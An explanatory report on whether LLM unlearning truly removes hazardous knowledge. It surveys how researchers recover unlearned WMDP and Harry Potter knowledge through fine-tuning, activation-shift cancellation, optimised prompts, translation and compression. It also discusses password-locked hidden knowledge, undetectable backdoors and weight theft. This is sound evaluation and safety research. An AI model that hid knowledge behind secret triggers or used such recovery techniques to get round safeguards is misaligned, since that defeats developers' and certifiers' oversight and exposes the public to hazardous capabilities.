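Nobody can check the information condition directly, because it compares the actual weights with weights from a training history that never happened. Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They collect facts that the model should lose, choosing ones where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others. They then split the facts at random into two sets, *T* and *V*. After the model unlearns both sets, the attacker fine-tunes it on *T* and tests it on *V*.

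Training on *T* can't teach the model the facts in *V*, because the two sets of facts are independent. But if unlearning only gave the model a general tendency not to output facts of this kind, training on *T* may remove that tendency for *V* too. Any *V* facts that come back must have remained in the weights after unlearning.

Using independent facts solves a problem with simpler relearning tests. If a model's scores recover after 50 steps of fine-tuning on the lost material, the evaluator cannot easily tell whether 50 steps is few enough to prove that the knowledge was hidden. When *T* teaches nothing about *V*, the evaluator can train for as long as seems useful without reteaching the answers.

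Deeb and Roger ran most of their experiments on Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model. Three of their datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from unrelated categories of MMLU, and a filtered version of WMDP. Many WMDP questions overlap or test a skill rather than knowledge, so they used a deliberately strict filter that kept only 785 of the 3,260 questions on biosecurity and cybersecurity. They divided each dataset into five splits of 157 questions, using four (628 questions) as *T* and one as *V*, and ran the test twice with a different *V* each time.

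They tried three unlearning methods:

- **Gradient difference** trains the model to find the forget texts less probable while it keeps learning from the retain texts.
- **RMU** pushes the activations on forget texts towards a random vector.
- **Random incorrect answer** trains the model on sentences that assert each of the wrong options.

Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to plain sentences but tested the models with four-option questions, because a method that impaired performance in only one format would not have removed any facts. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on material the models were meant to retain fell by no more than 5%.

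They report the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after training on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after training on } T}$$

For pretrained facts, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. This slightly overstates the attack's success, because a model without the information would still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 80%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, or roughly four-fifths of the original margin over guessing. The sample is also small, so each accuracy has a sampling error of up to 5.5 percentage points. Neither issue changes the conclusion that most of the information was still there.

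Stronger unlearning may not remove the targeted facts, even when it badly damages other knowledge. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, the level of random guessing. Training on *T* still brought accuracy on the forgotten facts back to a high level.

### The birthdays that stayed forgotten

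The fourth dataset gave a different result. It consisted of invented names with random birth years, which Deeb and Roger first had to teach the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but below 35% after the other two methods. An accuracy that low is hard to distinguish from ignorance, because a model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored up to 31.2% on *V* after they trained it on *T*.

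In the first version of the dataset, some names appeared twice with different birth years, and the attack recovered the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger corrected the data, and the attack no longer recovered the information.

They suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes to a model that are easy to undo. A reader of Roger's forum post about the work, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, offered another explanation. Random birthdays are unrelated, so the model may store each one separately, and training on some of them would then not revive the rest. If so, the low recovery rate would reflect a weak attack rather than successful removal. Someone pointed out in reply that exact years of historical events are nearly as unrelated as birthdays, yet the attack recovered those about as readily as the WMDP and MMLU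 facts.

Deeb and Roger's stress test is further evidence against the reader's explanation. They tested whether their attack could find knowledge that they had hidden on purpose. First they froze the second half of a model's layers and trained the rest on random birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy. Then they froze the first half, where the knowledge presumably sat, and applied gradient difference only to the second half. To encourage selective hiding, they used other random birthdays as the retain set, so the model had to suppress particular people's birth years and still give everyone else's. After many attempts, the best version scored 35% on the birthdays it was meant to forget and 82% on those it was meant to keep.

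Training on *T* quickly raised accuracy from 35% to 83%. If the four options are equally likely to be right, the model's answers at 83% accuracy carry at least 1.07 of the two bits needed to identify the correct one. These birthdays were as unrelated to one another as those in the main experiment, yet training on some of them restored accuracy on the others. The attack can therefore recover unrelated facts, which makes it more plausible that the two methods erased the fine-tuned birthdays.

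For a certifier, the birthdays are mostly a warning about test design. TOFU, the benchmark built on fictional authors, also uses fine-tuning to teach a model the facts it must later unlearn. A method could do well on TOFU and still fail to remove knowledge of pathogens, which a model learns in pretraining.

### What a pass would leave open

Deeb and Roger say their test can't guarantee that information is absent. It detects hiding that works similarly for *T* and *V*. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on *T* might leave *V* hidden. The attack also depends on fine-tuning working properly. Against RepNoise, a defence meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult, they recovered the information only after an extensive search through learning rates and training lengths, so an evaluator who stopped early might have certified the model.

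The test's restriction to separate facts matters more for dangerous capabilities. Someone who learns to write half of a set of computer programs will be better at writing the other half, so coding can't be divided into an independent *T* and *V*. Deeb and Roger accept that their test doesn't cover such abilities. Roger argues in his post that skills depend on facts that a developer could remove, such as the syntax of Python. A commenter replied that networks seem to store memorised facts and learned skills in different kinds of circuit, so a method that erases one might not erase the other. Making a weapon takes both facts and skills, but the thinned version of WMDP left out the questions that tested skills.

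Another approach is to look for information in the activations. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained linear probes on Llama models that had unlearned parts of TOFU or of MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter material. After each of the major methods they tested, the probes could tell whether a passage belonged to the forget set. They then divided the information about this label into a part that only the original model had, which they count as unlearned, and a part that both models share, which they call residual knowledge:

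$$I(Y;B) = I_{\text{unique}} + I_{\text{shared}}$$

where *B* stands for the original model's activations. They suggest that a shared part close to zero could serve as a certificate of unlearning.

It would be a weak one, because their *Y* is whether a passage belongs to the forget set, not what the passage states, and a model can detect a forbidden topic without storing any facts about it. RMU makes forbidden passages easier to detect, because it gives them all similar activations. Goel and colleagues also note that their estimate of the shared part is a lower bound. A high value is therefore good evidence that information remains, but a low value can't show that it has gone. Probes can also miss knowledge altogether. Deeb and Roger note that probes do badly on RMU models that jailbreaks can still get answers from.

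### As if the model had never seen the data

Privacy researchers do have a way to prove an upper bound, though on something else. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, defined certified removal by comparing two models: one that trained on all the data and then unlearned some, and one that trained without those data from the start. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. Write *D* for the training data, *F* for the forget set, and 𝒯 for any set of possible weights. Unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every 𝒯,

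$$\Pr[U(\theta_D) \in \mathcal{T}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_{D \setminus F} \in \mathcal{T}] + \delta$$

and the same holds with the two probabilities exchanged. The number ε limits how far the probabilities may differ by a multiplying factor, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

For example, 𝒯 could be the set of all weights that make a model good at virology. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, unlearning can be at most about 10.5% more likely than retraining to produce such a model. Someone given one of the two models at random can be at most 52.5% confident whether it was unlearned or retrained, even if they can read every weight. With ε = 1, the limit rises to 73%, a much weaker guarantee.

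The definition also covers attackers who change the weights. Fine-tuning, pruning and editing only turn one set of weights into another, so an attack on the unlearned model is about as likely to succeed as the same attack on the retrained one. *Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) notes the irony that researchers usually evaluate this white-box property with black-box tests, which use a model's outputs to infer whether it trained on a given example.

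The guarantee is easy to achieve for very simple models. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that stores only an average. If ten numbers average 5 and the person who supplied a 14 withdraws it, the developer computes (50 − 14)/9 = 4. Retraining on the other nine numbers would give exactly the same result, so ε and δ are both zero.

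In models with more weights, getting close to the retrained weights is not enough. Guo and colleagues imagine a linear model in which each training example affects only one weight, and a weight stays at exactly zero if its example never appears. If a developer tries to remove an example by shrinking its weight to 0.001, the result is very close to the retrained model, but anyone who reads the weights can tell that the example was there. Guo and colleagues' method estimates how the best weights would shift without the example and moves them accordingly. The remaining error gets smaller as the training set grows, and random noise added to the training objective hides it.

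Their proof covers linear models with convex losses, which have no false minimum where training can get stuck. Sekhari and colleagues study convex losses more generally and ask how many examples a developer can delete before the model does noticeably worse on new data. With *n* examples and *d* weights, the developer can delete on the order of *n*/*d*^(1/4) examples, but only about *n*/√*d* with methods that don't use information about which examples are deleted.

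Neural networks don't have convex losses. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) extends the guarantee to them by limiting the size of each training update and adding noise. In one version, it is enough for the noise to have a standard deviation of

$$\sigma = \frac{3}{\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{T}}\;(\gamma T C_1 + C_0)$$

where *T* is now the number of training steps, γ is the learning rate, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ are the size limits at the start and at each step. Halving ε doubles the noise, which also disturbs what the model should keep, so stricter promises quickly become expensive. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, add that researchers developed nearly all methods with proofs of this kind for models that give short answers from a fixed set, and that they don't carry over directly to generative AI.

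### Why deleting the data may leave the capability

If someone managed to certify a large language model in this way, the certificate would show that the model behaves about as it would have without the forget set, but not that it is harmless.

The same facts often appear elsewhere in the training data, in duplicates, paraphrases or independent sources. Yoon and colleagues argue that a correctly unlearned model should then still be able to answer, since it may use the sources that nobody asked it to forget. The definition requires this. If a retrained model fails a virology test 10% of the time, and unlearning meets the guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, then the unlearned model can fail at most about 11% of the time, and a stricter guarantee would lower that limit.

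Models also generalise. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer can delete a particular paper on designing viruses from the training data, but that "how to synthesize a toxic molecule" is not an item in a dataset. The model learns it as a pattern across many texts, most of them probably innocent. Similarly, an image model trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spiderman could still draw something that looks like him.

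The retraining condition does imply the information condition when the forget set contains everything that bears on the answer *Y*, because a model retrained without that set would contain no information about *Y*. With δ = 0, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is then at most 1.44ε bits, or 0.14 bit for ε = 0.1. But the developer would have to find every relevant text among billions and be sure that no combination of the remaining texts revealed the answer.

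Unlearning is also hard to prove. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, show that a developer can claim to have unlearned an example without changing the model. Standard training proceeds in steps, each following the average adjustment suggested by a small batch of examples, and different batches can suggest almost the same average. The developer can therefore replace each batch in the training log that contains the disputed example with another that produces almost the same step, and present the result as a plausible record of training without that example. The final weights are identical, so inspecting them cannot show which record is true. Thudi and colleagues conclude that an auditor can verify unlearning only by examining the process.

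This is a serious obstacle for someone who wants personal data deleted, but for dangerous capabilities it mainly shows that the retraining condition tests for the wrong thing. Weights that contain a usable recipe for a pathogen are just as dangerous whether or not a developer could have produced the same weights by training on other texts.

### Costly to regain

The cost condition is the most modest of the four and the closest to what a certifier needs to know. It requires only that the attacker's score stay below the threshold for every attack budget under a stated amount, even if the information is still in the weights. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that researchers dispute whether any unlearning method truly removes knowledge from the weights, but argues that making a capability even somewhat harder to restore reduces risk, particularly for closed models. Deeb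 and Roger concede that safety may only require information to be hard enough to reach. They prefer to aim for removal because people who try to measure how hard information is to reach tend to overestimate the difficulty.

Easy recovery doesn't always show that a model had kept the knowledge. One commenter on Roger's post imagined a magical scalpel that cuts everything about Harry Potter out of a model. The cut might leave a hole shaped so that a little fine-tuning on the books would restore everything. A test based on recovery would then be too harsh. The reply was that such a hole is little reassurance. For example, if the scalpel had replaced every fact with its opposite, an attacker who noticed could recover the truth by reversing the answers.

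Mutual information helps to settle the dispute. If the gap that unlearning leaves in the weights depends on the content of the books, the weights still carry information about them. If it doesn't, the new training data supplied the facts and the model only learned them quickly. The distinction may not matter much to a certifier worried about misuse, since the attacker gets the answers either way. That certifier needs to know how much effort the attack takes, and how that compares with the effort of teaching a model that never had the knowledge.

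### Knowledge behind a password

A comment in the same thread describes a harder case. If someone found a way to make models resist fine-tuning, they could use it to build a model that recalls some hazardous information only when the prompt contains a certain password. People without the password couldn't extract the information even if they held the weights. Deeb and Roger's test would indicate that the information was gone, although the model still contained it.

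The behaviour condition holds as long as the testers don't have the password. Whether the cost condition holds depends on the attacker, because most people can't regain the capability, but anyone who knows the password can do so without effort.

The information condition fails if the password is of ordinary length. A random 128-bit password has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. In principle, someone could try them until sensible text came out. No computer could try them all, but mutual information does not depend on how much computation the search needs. The retraining condition also fails, because it applies to every possible set of weights, including sets that no real test could recognise. The exception would be a random password as long as the hidden text. Every possible text of that length would then come out under some password, so the weights alone would reveal nothing. Shannon proved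 in 1949 that perfect secrecy needs a key at least that long.

This model's password would be a key in Kerckhoffs's sense, which ordinary unlearning lacks. It would be a bad key for an open-weight model, because if it leaked, the developer couldn't change it in the copies people had already downloaded.

Developers who used the same technique without adding a password might also leave the information in the weights, and testers would see the same failed attacks. The commenter doubts that anyone can make a model withstand fine-tuning by an attacker with full access and decent resources, and so expects tests like Deeb and Roger's to keep working. These tests are therefore reliable only as long as defences against fine-tuning keep failing.

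Cryptographic theory suggests the worry is sound in principle. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor, a behaviour that only a secret trigger sets off. For some simple kinds of network, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even if the tester has all the weights. So no practical inspection method can prove the absence of hidden behaviour in every model.

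The theorem is about deliberate concealment and doesn't cover large language models. The unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested hid pretrained facts so poorly that ordinary fine-tuning exposed them. But a certifier who examines only the finished weights has to trust that the developer didn't hide anything well, and can rely less on that trust only by also auditing how the developer trained the model.

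## What researchers recovered from unlearned models when they had the weights

Researchers who held the weights recovered nearly all the hazardous knowledge that the leading unlearning methods of 2024 seemed to have removed. In several experiments, the data they used for further training contained none of the missing facts, so the facts must have stayed in the model. A few methods from 2026 have resisted attacks much better, though mostly attacks that their own developers chose.

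### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, asked whether unlearning protects a model any better than ordinary refusal training. They assumed an attacker who could read and modify the model, including its activations while it ran, and who had the original model or could make an equivalent by fine-tuning. They acknowledged that RMU's inventors had promised protection only against black-box attackers, but wanted to know what the weights still contained.

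They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B. The first was the RMU model that Li and colleagues had published. The second was trained with negative preference optimization (NPO), which makes hazardous answers less likely than they are in a frozen copy of the original model. The third had safety training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to teach the model to prefer a refusal to the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of WMDP biosecurity questions each version answered correctly. The original model scored 64.4%.

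| Attack | What it changes | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers off intermediate layers | Nothing | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Optimised text before each question | Nothing | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Cancelling a shift in the activations | Activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Pruning a few weights | Weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
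| Fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | Weights | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | Weights | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

Li and colleagues found almost nothing when they probed RMU's activations for the right answers, and Łucki and colleagues got a similar result when they read the intermediate layers. But both methods read activations directly, and RMU scrambles them on hazardous text. Łucki and colleagues estimated the average shift that unlearning had added at each layer and cancelled it as the model ran. This returned the score to its original level without changing the weights.

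They also redesigned GCG, the automated prompt search that had produced only gibberish for Li and colleagues, to look for text that would keep the model from recognising a hazardous topic. They optimised one such text on six questions, and it raised the score on the whole set to 53.9%, so the earlier failure was due more to the search than to the model.

Researchers recovered more from models unlearned with RMU than from models given refusal training, under every attack except reading the intermediate layers. They recovered less from models unlearned with NPO than from either, but NPO lowered the score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it by only one point.

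### Why the unrelated examples matter

Fine-tuning on the forget set may just teach a model the answers again, but the retain set is designed not to overlap with the forget set. After fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples, the RMU model answered about 400 more of the 1,273 questions correctly, while its MMLU score changed by less than two points. Ten examples on other topics can't have taught the model 400 answers, so those answers must have come from the weights. The fine-tuning must have changed something general, such as the model's tendency to scramble hazardous text. With 1,000 retain-set examples, all three versions recovered fully.

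Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested a weaker attacker, who can fine-tune the unlearned model but has neither the original model nor the full forget set. This attacker might hold the weights or be a customer using a fine-tuning API. The fine-tuning data could cover the same subject as the test questions but could not contain their answers.

In one experiment, researchers trained a Llama 2 model on the Harry Potter books and then made it unlearn them. They then fine-tuned it on passages from the books, after removing every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily" before the fine-tuning and "Hermione Granger" after it. The researchers ran a similar test on TOFU, a benchmark of fictional authors, by leaving one book by each author out of the fine-tuning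 data and checking whether the model could name it. In both experiments, the attack recovered the missing names more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light. Heavier unlearning made recovery harder, and on TOFU so did too much fine-tuning.

For WMDP, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned model on paragraphs of general knowledge based on public articles, and checked that none directly answered a test question. They removed the multiple-choice options so that the model had to write its own answers, and GPT-4 scored those answers for relevance. On one question about influenza, the score fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after the fine-tuning. A relevant answer may still be wrong, so this is weaker evidence than the recovered names, but it suggests that an attacker may not need to start with any dangerous text.

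### Recovery by compression

People routinely compress models to save memory, which may accidentally undo unlearning. Compression to 4 bits rounds each weight to one of 16 levels. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examined unlearning methods that include some protection for the model's general usefulness. On average, the unlearned models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and 83% after 4-bit compression. Unlearning by plain gradient ascent, which has no such protection, appeared to survive compression only because it had ruined the model.

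Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, attribute this to how little unlearning changes the weights. In the methods they measured, it typically moved a weight by only 1/47 to 1/828 of the gap between two neighbouring levels. A shift that small changes the rounded value only if the weight is already next to a boundary. Nearly all the weights therefore round to the same level as before unlearning, and the compressed model is almost identical to the compressed original.

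Sadhu and colleagues' own method, MANSU, first looks for the parts of the network that produce the forbidden answers. It changes only about 3% of the weights, then enlarges any change too small to survive rounding. When they compressed a Llama 3.1 8B model treated this way, its score on WMDP biosecurity questions fell by another four points, whereas models treated with gradient-based methods regained a few points. Its MMLU score stayed within three points of the original model's. They prove that no changed weight can round back to its old level, although their code only approximates the gap between levels to within a factor of ten. The proof covers compression but does not cover fine-tuning.

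Other tests show that how much compression undoes unlearning depends on the unlearning method. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) used four measures from the MUSE benchmark. On one, compression raised the score of a model unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, from 0 to 71.3, compared with 94.0 for the compressed original. RMU's scores fell on all four. This roughly reverses Łucki and colleagues' finding that RMU was easier to undo than NPO, so a certifier can't rank methods by a single attack. *KUDA* (2026) also reports a method that survives both 4-bit and 8-bit compression.

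An unlearning method that forgets better is not necessarily harder to reverse. *DurableUn* (2026) compared seven methods on TOFU, and the one that forgot best had the largest relative recovery, nearly nineteenfold. That ratio exaggerates the recovery because the score rose only from 0.008 to about 0.15.

### LUNAR, before and after an adapted attack

LUNAR is an unlearning method that retrains a single matrix in the network to redirect activations on forbidden questions to a region that produces "I don't know" responses. Its developers reported that it withstood several white-box attacks, including compression and reading answers from intermediate layers. In 2026, researchers re-examined it with attacks designed around the single redirection, using a Llama 2 7B model that had unlearned a set of invented legal contracts.

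After unlearning with LUNAR, the model answered correctly about 5% of the time. When the tester asked each question 16 times, the model got at least one answer right for about 30% of the questions, so it still revealed some of the knowledge before any retraining. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when its answer resembled the correct one, raised its single-try score to 60%. This training mostly changed layers before LUNAR's matrix, not the matrix itself, so that the activations no longer triggered the redirection.

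The second attack cancelled the redirection directly. When the tester had the original model for comparison, this restored every answer. Without the original, the tester estimated the redirection by comparing questions the model refused with questions it answered, and the score reached 45%.

Sadhu and colleagues propose a measure that should catch this kind of unlearning. It estimates how much each connection contributes to the forbidden answers before and after unlearning, then divides the sum of the differences by the original total. LUNAR scores about zero, which means the parts that produce the answers are intact. A high score is less informative, because MANSU scored 1.14 but the same method applied to randomly chosen parts of the network still scored 0.74.

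### How much prompts alone recovered

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, attacked the same published RMU model without using its weights. They rephrased the biosecurity questions, translated them into other languages, or put five solved questions from another subject before them. Their scoring gave no credit when the model failed to answer, so the unlearned model started at 14.6%, below chance. Translating the questions into Hindi worked best, raising the score to 29.3%, compared with 66.3% for the original model.

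Even the rise to 29.3% probably overstates what the prompts recovered. Judging by the figures, the model answered about 37% of the questions at first and about 91% in Hindi, while its accuracy on those it answered fell from 39.1% to 32.1%, so the translation mainly got it to answer more often. Doshi and Stickland then briefly fine-tuned the model on ordinary web text, and its score rose to 65.7%, nearly its level before unlearning. A tester who could only send prompts would have missed this recovery and seen a model close to guessing.

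Prompting worked better against LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. Translating the prompts into Hindi raised a Llama 3 8B model's score from 3.0% to 37.4%, about half of its 71.0% score before unlearning.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) compared prompt-only attacks with attacks that use the weights, across five unlearning methods. Llama 3 8B scored 69.1% on the biosecurity questions before unlearning and 27.4% after unlearning with OrthoGrad. Two prompt-only attacks left the score at about 25%, but optimised text, which the tester finds by using the weights without changing them, raised it to 62.5%. Optimised text usually recovered more than prompt-only attacks, but there were exceptions. When Zephyr-7B was unlearned with ELM, a multi-turn conversation raised its score from 26.6% to 54.1%, more than optimised text did.

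Diamant and colleagues also attacked the published RMU model with the improved search that Łucki and colleagues had designed, but reached only 36.4%, compared with the earlier team's 53.9%. Two competent teams can therefore get very different scores from the same model with the same type of attack, and a certificate based on the lower score would have been misleading.

### Did the attacks teach the answers?

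A strong attack may supply the answer instead of drawing it out of the unlearned model. Diamant and colleagues planned to use PAIR, in which one language model writes prompts to break another, but the attacking model sometimes stated the correct answer in its prompt. They could filter out those cases but not subtler hints, so they dropped the attack.

Chen, Xu and colleagues demonstrated the problem most clearly in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). A language model turns each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. A soft token is a list that the attacker chooses directly, and it needn't correspond to any word. The attacker adjusts the list until the model produces a particular text, so the attacker must already know that text.

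On TOFU, Chen and colleagues needed an average of 2.95 soft tokens to extract an answer from a Llama 2 model that had learned about the fictional authors, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven different unlearning methods. They needed 3.07 for a Llama 2 model that had never seen the authors. The attack couldn't distinguish a model that knew the answers from one that had never learned them, so its success after unlearning doesn't show that the seven methods failed.

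They also extracted random strings, which no model could have learned in training. One soft token was enough to extract 150 random characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. This is unsurprising because a soft token can hold far more information than the string. A string of 150 characters, each chosen at random from 94 possibilities, contains about 980 bits. A soft token for a model of this size is a list of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each gives the attacker more than 65,000 bits, compared with about 15 for an ordinary token from a vocabulary of 32,000.

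Feng, Xu and colleagues extend the objection to optimised text and fine-tuning in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They propose that tests add as little new information to the model as possible, and that evaluators agree on a limit and disclose it. By contrast, *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) measures recovery by how much an audit improves the model's predictions of the forgotten text, which would also include any improvement from what the auditor had taught the model.

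Feng and colleagues object that the optimised text of Łucki and colleagues could contain the correct answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions, since those answers take about 1,430 bits and a hundred tokens can carry about 1,500. This estimate shows that the text has room for the answers, but not that it contains them. Łucki and colleagues fitted the text to only six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and there was no obvious way for the search to find the rest.

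Feng and colleagues also fitted a text to seven questions, using a small model that they had overtrained on the test. Adding this text before questions to the ordinary version of that model raised its accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. They take this as evidence that the text supplied knowledge, but it might equally have helped a weak model use what it already knew.

Their point about answer formats is stronger. When the RMU model had to write out its answers, the optimised text raised its accuracy from 10.6% to 26.3%, while the original model scored 59.7%. The attack recovered about a third of the loss, compared with 70% when the model only had to choose a letter. Fine-tuning also restored less when Feng and colleagues scored the probability of the answer's text, especially for NPO. A model that picks the right letter on hundreds of extra questions must have some information about them, so letter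 scores are good evidence that knowledge survived, but they are poor evidence that an attacker would get usable instructions.

Even fine-tuning on unrelated data can make a model appear to recover knowledge it never had. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model that had never seen TOFU on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about some of its authors. Accuracy on questions about the other authors rose significantly, although the authors were unrelated, presumably because the questions shared patterns that gave away the answers. To correct for this, evaluators can run the same attack on a never-trained baseline, as Chen and colleagues did, and count only the difference as recovery.

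The objection does not apply to recovery by compression. Rounding is a fixed calculation on the weights and uses no outside data, so whatever the compressed model knows was already in the unlearned one. The objection is also weak against the names that Hu and colleagues recovered, since it is hard to see how passages without "Hermione" could teach a model to write it. It is similarly weak against the test by Deeb and Roger, who trained the model on some facts and tested it on others.

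Cancelling the shift in RMU's activations is nearly as convincing, because an average over many questions can hold little of the answer to each. The original model supplied part of that average, but an earlier attack had already reached 54.2% by removing a single direction from every layer. The ten retain-set examples are probably too few to teach the patterns that Feng and colleagues found, though a never-trained baseline would strengthen the case.

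The results from the five forget-set examples and the optimised text are weaker evidence. For LUNAR, cancelling the redirection without the original model is stronger evidence than the reinforcement learning result, because the reinforcement learning needed the correct answers to calculate its rewards. Soft-token results are evidence about unlearning only if the attack works less well on a model that never had the knowledge.

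### The strongest results of 2026

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, report the best resistance to fine-tuning for knowledge learned in pretraining. They noticed that hazardous text pushes a model's weights in many directions, the strongest of which mostly reflect material also found in harmless text, such as common words and general virology terms. Earlier unlearning methods and attackers' fine-tuning both concentrated their changes in these directions, which would explain why attackers undid the unlearning so easily. RepSelect suppresses the strongest directions and makes its changes in the weaker ones, which are more specific to the hazardous facts.

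Sondej and colleagues gave the attacker hazardous texts about some WMDP questions and measured recall on 95 others, so the training data did not contain the answers. They trained for ten passes over the data and reported the attacker's best result. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probability the model gave to each token of the correct biosecurity answer rose only from 0.017 to 0.033. Accuracy stayed at 0.1% when the prompt included solved examples, compared with 51.7% for the unmodified model. Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect kept the probability down by 4 to 40 times as much as the best rival method did, and MMLU scores stayed within one or two points of the original.

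This is real progress, but the test favoured the defender in one respect. Sondej and colleagues chose the settings for every method, over 30 trials, to minimise the score after this same fine-tuning attack. They also tried an adaptive attack that imitated RepSelect's own calculation, but it recovered less than plain fine-tuning. This result is little evidence of what a better-designed attack could do, and they invite other researchers to build one.

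RepSelect worked much less well on tendencies than on knowledge. After fine-tuning, the probability of each token in harmful responses about animal abuse was only 13% below the original. Sondej and colleagues point out that this makes a 50-token response about a thousand times less likely. But that figure applies to one exact wording, and a model can express the same harmful content in many others.

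*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (2026) describes a method that overwrites private facts with false ones. One attacker knew the details of four of the five protected people and retrained the model until it recalled all four perfectly, but this did not recover the fifth person's details. Another attacker, who knew the exact false data and training settings, tried to reverse the overwriting and failed every time. Overwriting a few personal details is a much smaller task than removing a field of knowledge.

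Low recovery can also mean that unlearning did too little or too much. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) ran the same relearning attack on unlearned versions of four models. Versions that unlearning had barely changed recovered almost nothing, because they still had nearly all of the targeted knowledge. Recovery was also low in some versions that unlearning had badly damaged, and in one case the attack partly restored the model's general abilities without bringing back the targeted knowledge.

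*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports resistance to recovery throughout 100 steps of fine-tuning. But one version of the method lowered Gemma's score on WMDP cybersecurity questions only from 41.1% to 39.1%, which left very little to recover. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes an addition to existing unlearning methods that reduced recovery on WMDP and MUSE after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning, though on a model with only about three billion weights.

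Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, unlearned a dataset in stages so that an attacker who relearned one part would not automatically recover the others. The method worked against fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. When they fine-tuned on raw text instead, accuracy on the parts the method protected best rose by another ten points on average. The same switch added only five points against ordinary RMU, so the stronger attack had been easy to overlook until it was tested on a better defence.

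## Whether a hosted model should be certified as if its weights were exposed

People who use a hosted model never receive its weights, so they can't prune it, edit its activations or fine-tune a private copy. A certifier might conclude that attacks of that kind don't matter for such a model. There is an argument for treating the weights as exposed anyway, and it has three premises:

1. Someone may steal the weights or leak them.
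2. Some hosts let customers fine-tune the model, which changes the weights.
3. Nobody can try every prompt, so a test in which the evaluator tampers with the weights gives a margin of safety against prompts that nobody has thought of.

The first premise holds for some attackers and the second for some hosts. The third is the most interesting, but it is a reason to give evaluators the weights, not to assume that attackers have them.

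### Theft and leaks

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) studied the first premise. Its researchers interviewed about thirty experts and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights, from cracking passwords and bribing employees to armed break-ins. Attackers had already used the great majority of these against real systems. The researchers then defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should usually stop.

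| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees |
| 4 | Leading state hacking groups, in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 was not yet possible, and the leading companies still seem well short of it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But in an August risk report, also described by Faisal, Anthropic itself treated sophisticated insiders and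 states that use previously unknown software flaws as outside the scope of its safeguards. It added that no frontier developer could stop such attackers.

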